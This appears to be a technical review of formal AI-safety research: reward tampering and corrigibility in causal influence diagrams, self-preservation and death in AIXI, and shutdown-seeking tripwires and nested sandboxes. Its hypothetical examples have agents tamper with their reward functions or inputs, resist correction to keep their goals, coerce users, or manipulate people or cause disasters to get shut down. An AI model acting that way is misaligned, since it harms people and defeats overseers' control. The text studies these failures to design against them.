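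They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decision problems. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. Influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if a path of arrows leads from a decision through that variable to a reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the agent has that goal, because a variable that can affect another may not do so.

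Their running example is a small gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program that computes the reward starts with the values reversed, so it rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both values. Two other tiles let the agent flip the values itself.

An ordinary reward maximiser sets both values to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. It behaves like the hedonistic agent because it counts whatever reward the future program will give.

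Everitt and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with perhaps the earliest remedy, in which the agent judges all future states by its current reward function. If that function changes, the agent may undo its own work, first pushing rocks into the goal area and later removing them. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency (TI) and describe two ways for an agent to deal with it.

A *TI-considering* agent, which is the realistic agent under a new name, takes the change in its reward function into account when it plans. In the gridworld, it avoids the user and the two other tiles and keeps gathering rocks. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions. It doesn't avoid the user or flip the values, and it gathers diamonds as intended. The user's tile lies on its path, so it accepts the correction without seeking it.

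The TI-ignoring agent behaves exactly as the ignorant agent did on the two questions from 2016. Its indifference to changes in its goals was a defect in 2016 because it could lead to accidental self-damage, but here it makes the agent corrigible. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether it matters more for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They cite work suggesting that whether an agent is TI-considering or TI-ignoring may also depend on the training algorithm. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may be naturally TI-considering, while Q-learning, which learns as if the agent will take the best available action at each later step, may be naturally TI-ignoring.

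The diagrams also split modification independence into three assumptions:

- The reward function is *private*, so changing it does not directly affect the world. This fails if an agent changes its goals to convince others that it will cooperate.
- It is *uninformative* about how the world will develop. This fails if the user's reaction to a change would tell the agent something useful.
- It is *state-based*, so it rewards states of the world and attaches no value to what future reward functions look like.

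Under all three assumptions, a TI-considering agent's only possible motive towards its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no motive to influence its reward function, and this result needs only the private and state-based assumptions. The single assumption of 2016 had combined these conditions.

Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that plan for corrections without resisting them. A *direct learning* agent is a value learner that treats the user's feedback as evidence about the intended reward function. In the gridworld, it goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the correction is trustworthy. It learns more about a fixed goal, so it avoids the realistic agent's motive to stop learning. But its designer must specify how feedback relates to what the user wants, and an agent with a bad specification may dismiss a valid correction. It may also interrogate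 the user by force to get information.

A *counterfactual* agent pursues the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Its actions can't change what would have happened under the safe policy, so it gains nothing by manipulating the user. But it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. The suggested compromise is to make an agent of either kind TI-ignoring about changes to its learning process, so that the user can replace the process if it goes wrong.

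### When the reward function sees false inputs

Theorem 16 leaves open the possibility that a sound reward function receives false information. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, "RF-input tampering" (RF stands for reward function). In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived and stops driving.

"Wireheading" has different meanings in the earlier and later papers, which can mislead anyone who reads them together. In 2016, the term included false inputs as a central case but excluded an agent's changes to its own goals. The later paper mentions "wireheading" as a common name for tampering with the reward function's code or output, and uses "reward tampering" for the whole family of problems.

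In a second gridworld, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then visiting the goal area.

One solution is to let the reward function depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, such a function can reward the agent only while it follows that policy. In the gridworld, it would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops. Everitt and colleagues admit that this is impractical in its simplest form, because a designer who knew the right policy could usually program it directly.

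Hibbard's solution, the more promising one, bases reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that knows it put a fake diamond on the lens gets no reward for it. In the gridworld, the agent starts with accurate observations and can clear the fakes later, so a model trained to predict observations does better if it keeps track of the real diamonds.

The reward function must, however, be able to read the agent's beliefs, and further training may change how the agent represents them. For example, one model might encode 90 per cent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. The designer therefore faces the choice between TI-considering and TI-ignoring designs again. A TI-considering agent may try to preserve its predictive model, while a TI-ignoring one has no motive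 to influence it if the model is private and the reward function is fixed.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent can combine belief-based rewards with a TI-ignoring design and, under reasonable assumptions, have no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function or its inputs. This conclusion is about the goals a design creates, and a designer still needs a good reward function. They left it to later experiments to implement the designs as practical algorithms and check that these behave as predicted from the diagrams.

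## Proofs about death in AIXI and the dispute over their meaning

The agents in the self-modification paper can ruin themselves but cannot die, because the environment always sends them another percept. Martin and colleagues studied agents whose percepts may stop, and found that an agent's attitude to death can depend only on whether its rewards are positive or negative. The proof is short and correct, but it treats a technical feature of AIXI's beliefs as a chance of dying, an interpretation that Hutter and his coauthors questioned in a later paper.

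### Semimeasure loss as the chance of death

Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture produce percepts for a while and then halt, or keep running without ever producing another. No algorithm can pick out all such programs in advance (this is a form of the halting problem), so AIXI can't exclude them. A program that might fall silent gives the possible next percepts a total probability of less than 1. Mathematicians call such an incomplete distribution a *semimeasure*. The shortfall, in a single environment or in the whole mixture, is the *semimeasure loss*:

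L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a), summed over all percepts e

If an environment assigns probability 0.6 to one percept and 0.3 to the only other, the loss is 0.1. Martin and colleagues interpret this as a 10 per cent chance that the agent dies at this step. If no percept arrives, the agent's policy has no input, so the agent never acts again. The loss of the true environment is the actual probability of death, and the loss of AIXI's mixture is AIXI's estimate of it.

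One could instead model death as a permanent state in which the agent receives the same percept for ever. Theorem 5 shows that the two definitions lead to the same behaviour if the reward in that state is 0. To prove it, Martin and colleagues take an environment with some loss and add a "death percept" with a reward of 0. At each step, the new percept gets exactly the missing probability, and once it has occurred it always recurs, so the probabilities now add up to 1. Histories without the death percept keep their probabilities and rewards, so their contribution to a policy's value is unchanged. Every step after death contributes 0. Each policy therefore has the same value in both environments.

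Suppose an agent earns 0.5 at each step it survives, faces a 10 per cent risk of death per step, and has a discount factor γ of 0.9. Either definition gives its future a value of about 2.37, compared with 5 without the risk. The agent needs no explicit concept of death to take the risk into account. But the calculation also sets the reward for being dead at 0, a number no designer chose.

### Subtracting 1 from every reward

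The next two theorems concern AIμ, the agent that knows the true environment. Theorem 7 states that if rewards are never negative, AIμ will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. Such an action has a value of 0, and Martin and colleagues assume that some other action has a nonzero value, which must then be positive. Theorem 8 states that if all rewards are negative, AIμ takes a fatal action whenever one is available, because every future in which it survives for at least one step has a negative value.

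The table shows the effect on an agent that can either live safely for ever at 0.5 a step or die at once.

| Option | Value with original rewards | Value after subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 5 | −5 |
| Die, with death as missing probability | 0 | 0 |
| Die, with death as a state whose reward also shifts | 0 | −10 |

In ordinary reinforcement learning, where probabilities sum to 1, every policy receives some reward at every step. The same subtraction of 1 therefore lowers every policy's value by exactly 10 and leaves their order unchanged, as the last row of the table shows. When death is modeled as missing probability, the subtraction applies only while the agent is alive, so a policy that leads to a short life loses less than one that leads to a long life.

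The constant subtracted from every reward sets the average reward below which a safe life is worse than death. If the agent receives 0.5 a step, subtracting 0.3 leaves it with 0.2, and it still prefers to live, while subtracting 0.5 makes it indifferent. Martin and colleagues therefore describe the reward range as a parameter of the agent's drive to preserve itself. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change whether the agent prefers to live, because a reward of 0 stays at 0.

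Theorem 7 does not establish a general instinct for survival, because an agent with positive rewards may still accept a serious risk of death if the reward is high enough. Suppose the agent in the table could take a single gamble with a 10 per cent chance of death, followed by a reward of 0.9 per step if it survived. The gamble would be worth 8.1, compared with 5 for a safe life.

Later writing from Hutter's group is inconsistent on this point. Catt's *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes an adapted draft of the first chapter of Hutter, Quarel and Catt's textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The draft presents semimeasure loss as death, citing Martin and colleagues, but also justifies keeping rewards between 0 and 1 by claiming that positive linear transformations never change an agent's behaviour. Theorem 8 is a counterexample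 to this claim, which holds only where there is no semimeasure loss.

### What an agent learns by surviving

AIXI has to estimate its chance of death from experience, although it never experiences dying. Theorem 9 shows that in a safe, computable environment this estimate still converges to the correct value, 0, as the general convergence of AIXI's predictions would suggest.

When the true environment is risky, Martin and colleagues compare it with a safe twin, which they construct by scaling up the probabilities at each step to sum to 1. In the earlier example, 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3. The twin produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent. Theorem 10 shows that AIXI's belief in the risky environment never rises relative to its belief in the twin.

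If the risk of death is 10 per cent per step, the risky environment assigns each percept the agent receives 0.9 times the probability that its risk-free twin does. Surviving ten steps therefore multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If AIXI considers only these two environments and starts with even odds, its belief in the risky one falls from 50 per cent to about 26 per cent. Only death would raise that belief, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, a term they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

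They find the result counterintuitive, but the inference is sound. If a large group of agents were split evenly between the risky environment and its twin, 26 per cent of those still alive after ten steps would be in the risky one. AIXI, having survived ten steps, would assign the same probability to being there. The survivors in the risky environment have been lucky, but they could not learn this from their experience.

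Theorem 11 extends this to AIXI's whole mixture. Whatever sequence of actions AIXI takes in a computable risky environment, its estimate of the chance of death on that sequence goes to 0 "with probability 1", as measured by the true environment. This phrase is awkward because the limit concerns only agents that live for ever, and living for ever can have probability 0 in the true environment. At a constant 10 per cent risk of death per step, for example, the probability of surviving n steps is 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks to 0. The cases in which the theorem's limit holds then have probability 0, as do the exceptions.

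The proof supports the more useful statement that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death goes to 0 with probability 1 in the safe twin, where "with probability 1" has its usual meaning. It shows that the expected squared differences between AIXI's predictions and the twin's, summed over all time, are at most ln 2 times the Kolmogorov complexity of the twin. The expectation is over the histories that the twin would produce, in which the agent always survives. The theorem also makes sense as written if the true risk shrinks fast enough. With a 10 per cent risk at the first step and a tenth of the previous risk at each later one, about 89 per cent of agents live for ever, and the theorem applies to almost all of them.

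Few agents facing a constant 10 per cent risk of death at each step would become nearly certain that they are safe. They receive nine percepts on average before they die. An agent that starts with a 50 per cent belief that it is in the risky environment must survive 44 steps to bring that belief below 1 per cent, and only about one in a hundred survives that long.

AIXI's growing confidence also covers only the actions it takes. Martin and colleagues imagine an agent that can stay where it is, which is always safe, or jump off a cliff, which is always fatal. If it never jumps, its history is equally likely in the true environment and in one where jumping does no harm, so the relative weight of the two never changes. AIXI may become sure that it will not die while still believing that jumping could kill it. It would have to jump and survive to become convinced that the cliff is harmless.

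Catt's summary, that AIXI will not test its own immortality, is too general, because the cliff is one example and AIXI may well jump if it expects enough reward at the bottom. An agent that avoids every such test also loses the guarantee of becoming optimal in the long run in every environment. Another chapter of the thesis shows that an agent that explores enough to achieve this will eventually be incapacitated. It proposes an alternative called Mentee, which gives up that guarantee for safety by leaving exploration to a human mentor.

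### Death-seeking as a tripwire

Martin and colleagues suggest using Theorem 8 to design a kind of tripwire. Bostrom had discussed tripwires, which shut an AI system down when it meets some condition that signals danger. A sufficiently intelligent system might find a way around any condition its designers wrote down, but an agent with only negative rewards would need no explicit condition. While it was too weak to destroy itself, it would work at its tasks to make its rewards less negative. Once it became competent enough to end its existence, it would do so instead of improving itself towards superintelligence.

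They call the proposal tentative and note that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk. Giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be "a significant design challenge". Theorem 8 doesn't help with that challenge, because it shows only that AIμ will take a fatal action that is already available. It doesn't limit what the agent might do to obtain one, or the harm the action might cause others. Hutter still recommended negative rewards in a later keynote, transcribed on a forum as *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*.

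Philosophers have since developed the idea without AIXI. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Designers would make shutdown hard to reach and offer it in exchange for useful work. To guard against a system that learns to hack, they could lock its shutdown button in a safe that opens to anyone who breaks a cryptographic code. A system that learned to hack would then use the skill to turn itself off. Goldstein and Robinson add that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, and that a system that has shut down can't keep using resources to make sure it has reached its goal. Citing Martin and colleagues, they also say that negative rewards would build the goal into the learning process, whereas a system trained to press a shutdown button may come to value the button and disable it so that it can press it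 without shutting down.

The main objection comes from Soares and colleagues, who warned in 2015 that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down, and might behave as badly as possible until they did. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this kind of failure is safe, because designers can study it and try again. Designers could also respond to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which leaves the system running with too little computing power to do anything more. This reply is convincing if the system produces disturbing pictures to annoy its owners, but much less so if its quickest route to shutdown is to cause a disaster. Goldstein and Robinson mention one system that uses a bomb, and another that regards all its copies as itself and tries to destroy the world to get rid of them.

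Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, credits both earlier papers and tries to specify when the method would work. He places the system inside two nested sandboxes, software enclosures that restrict what it can reach. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, and an off switch sits just outside it. Any dangerous ability should be enough to escape the inner sandbox, and a system that can't escape works on a secondary task.

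Conitzer then gives an informal proof that nobody will ever create a dangerous system if four conditions hold. Every dangerous level of ability must lie above some lower level that is enough to reach the switch. Developers must test a system between those two levels before building a stronger one. That system must press the switch immediately, and the developers must then stop. The proof is trivial given these conditions, and Conitzer offers it mainly to show how much one has to assume. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, since a company whose product keeps turning itself off has an obvious motive to strengthen the inner sandbox and continue. Society might also come to depend on a system that reaches the switch only years later.

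Other critics doubt the goal would produce the intended behaviour. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent may confuse reward for reaching a goal with the value of getting closer to it. Such an agent would get a kind of reward for each step towards shutdown, so it could have a reason to stay on and keep getting more. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) raises the opposite worry, that an agent which shuts down at the first opportunity is "fairly safe" but does no work. How much usefulness is worth giving up depends on how strongly other designs would resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the case for expecting dangerous resistance still needs a fuller defence.

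### Loss as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question the first step of the death paper. When a program in AIXI's mixture stops producing percepts, this may only mean that the program is a poor predictor. They know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a real chance of death. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Cole Wyeth also writes that the death interpretation has not been "sufficiently justified".

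They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. If the two possible percepts have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the remaining 0.1 could belong to either. The first percept's probability is then between 0.6 and 0.7, and the second's is between 0.3 and 0.4. The semimeasure represents the set of complete probability distributions that fit these limits, which theorists call a credal set.

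An agent with many distributions needs a rule for choosing among policies. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, which values a policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set. For discounted rewards, the worst case is that the agent gets the lowest possible reward for ever once the predictions run out:

V(π) = E[ rewards up to step T + r_min · (total discount weight after T) ]

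Here T is the last step before the predictions end, and r_min is the lowest reward the environment's definition allows. If r_min is 0, the formula gives the same value as the death reading, as Wyeth and Hutter prove in their Theorem 11. A pessimistic agent that expects only zero rewards therefore behaves the same as one that expects to be dead.

The readings give different results in the environment Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous". Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction each time. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. On the death reading, the agent chooses action 1, because always choosing it is worth 1, while always choosing action 2 is worth only 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. The terms in this sum shrink by a factor of four because both the weight and the chance of survival halve at each step.

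On the ignorance reading, the lowest possible reward is 1, so the agent assumes it will receive at least 1 at every step whatever happens. Action 2 adds another 1 at each step the agent survives, which is worth 1/3 in total. The action's value is therefore 4/3, and the agent now prefers it. This result depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible. Adding a reward of 0 that the environment never pays would lower the value of action 2 back to 2/3.

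On this reading, negative rewards no longer make the agent seek death. Every distribution in the credal set sums to 1, so subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the expected value under each distribution by the same amount. The worst case also falls by that amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In the example with γ at 0.9 and rewards originally from 0 to 1, living is worth −5 after the subtraction. Jumping off the cliff leads to complete ignorance, so the agent assumes a reward of −1 forever and values the jump at −10. More generally, an action that removes all predictions gets the lowest value any future could have, and no shift in the rewards can make it attractive.

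The survival theorems also no longer seem paradoxical. Programs that stop predicting lose weight to programs that continue, as one would expect of any good prediction method. This reweighting does not involve any conclusion about AIXI's own mortality.

Wyeth and Hutter also give a technical argument for their reading. A computer can approximate the worst-case value from below if it can approximate the utility function and the agent's probabilities in the same way. The value under the death reading can't generally be approximated this way when rewards are negative. They acknowledge that this improvement doesn't directly make AIXI easier to approximate. They call their analysis "exploratory and not very deep", and concede that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. One could instead rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, which would remove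 both death and ignorance from the model. The 2024 textbook had already listed several conjectured ways to complete a semimeasure, and Wyeth and Hutter develop one that counts finite histories as possible outcomes.

None of this invalidates the theorems about AIμ. If the true environment can stop sending percepts, its missing probability is by definition a chance of death, and an agent that knows this and maximises the standard value will behave as Theorems 7 and 8 describe. Interpreting the missing probability as ignorance is more persuasive for AIXI's mixture, where its amount before any experience depends on how many short programs stop producing output, not on evidence of danger. A designer who wanted a tripwire would therefore be safer modelling shutdown as an explicit outcome with its own utility than relying on the implicit reward of 0 for the missing probability. The later shutdown-seeking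 proposals in effect do this.
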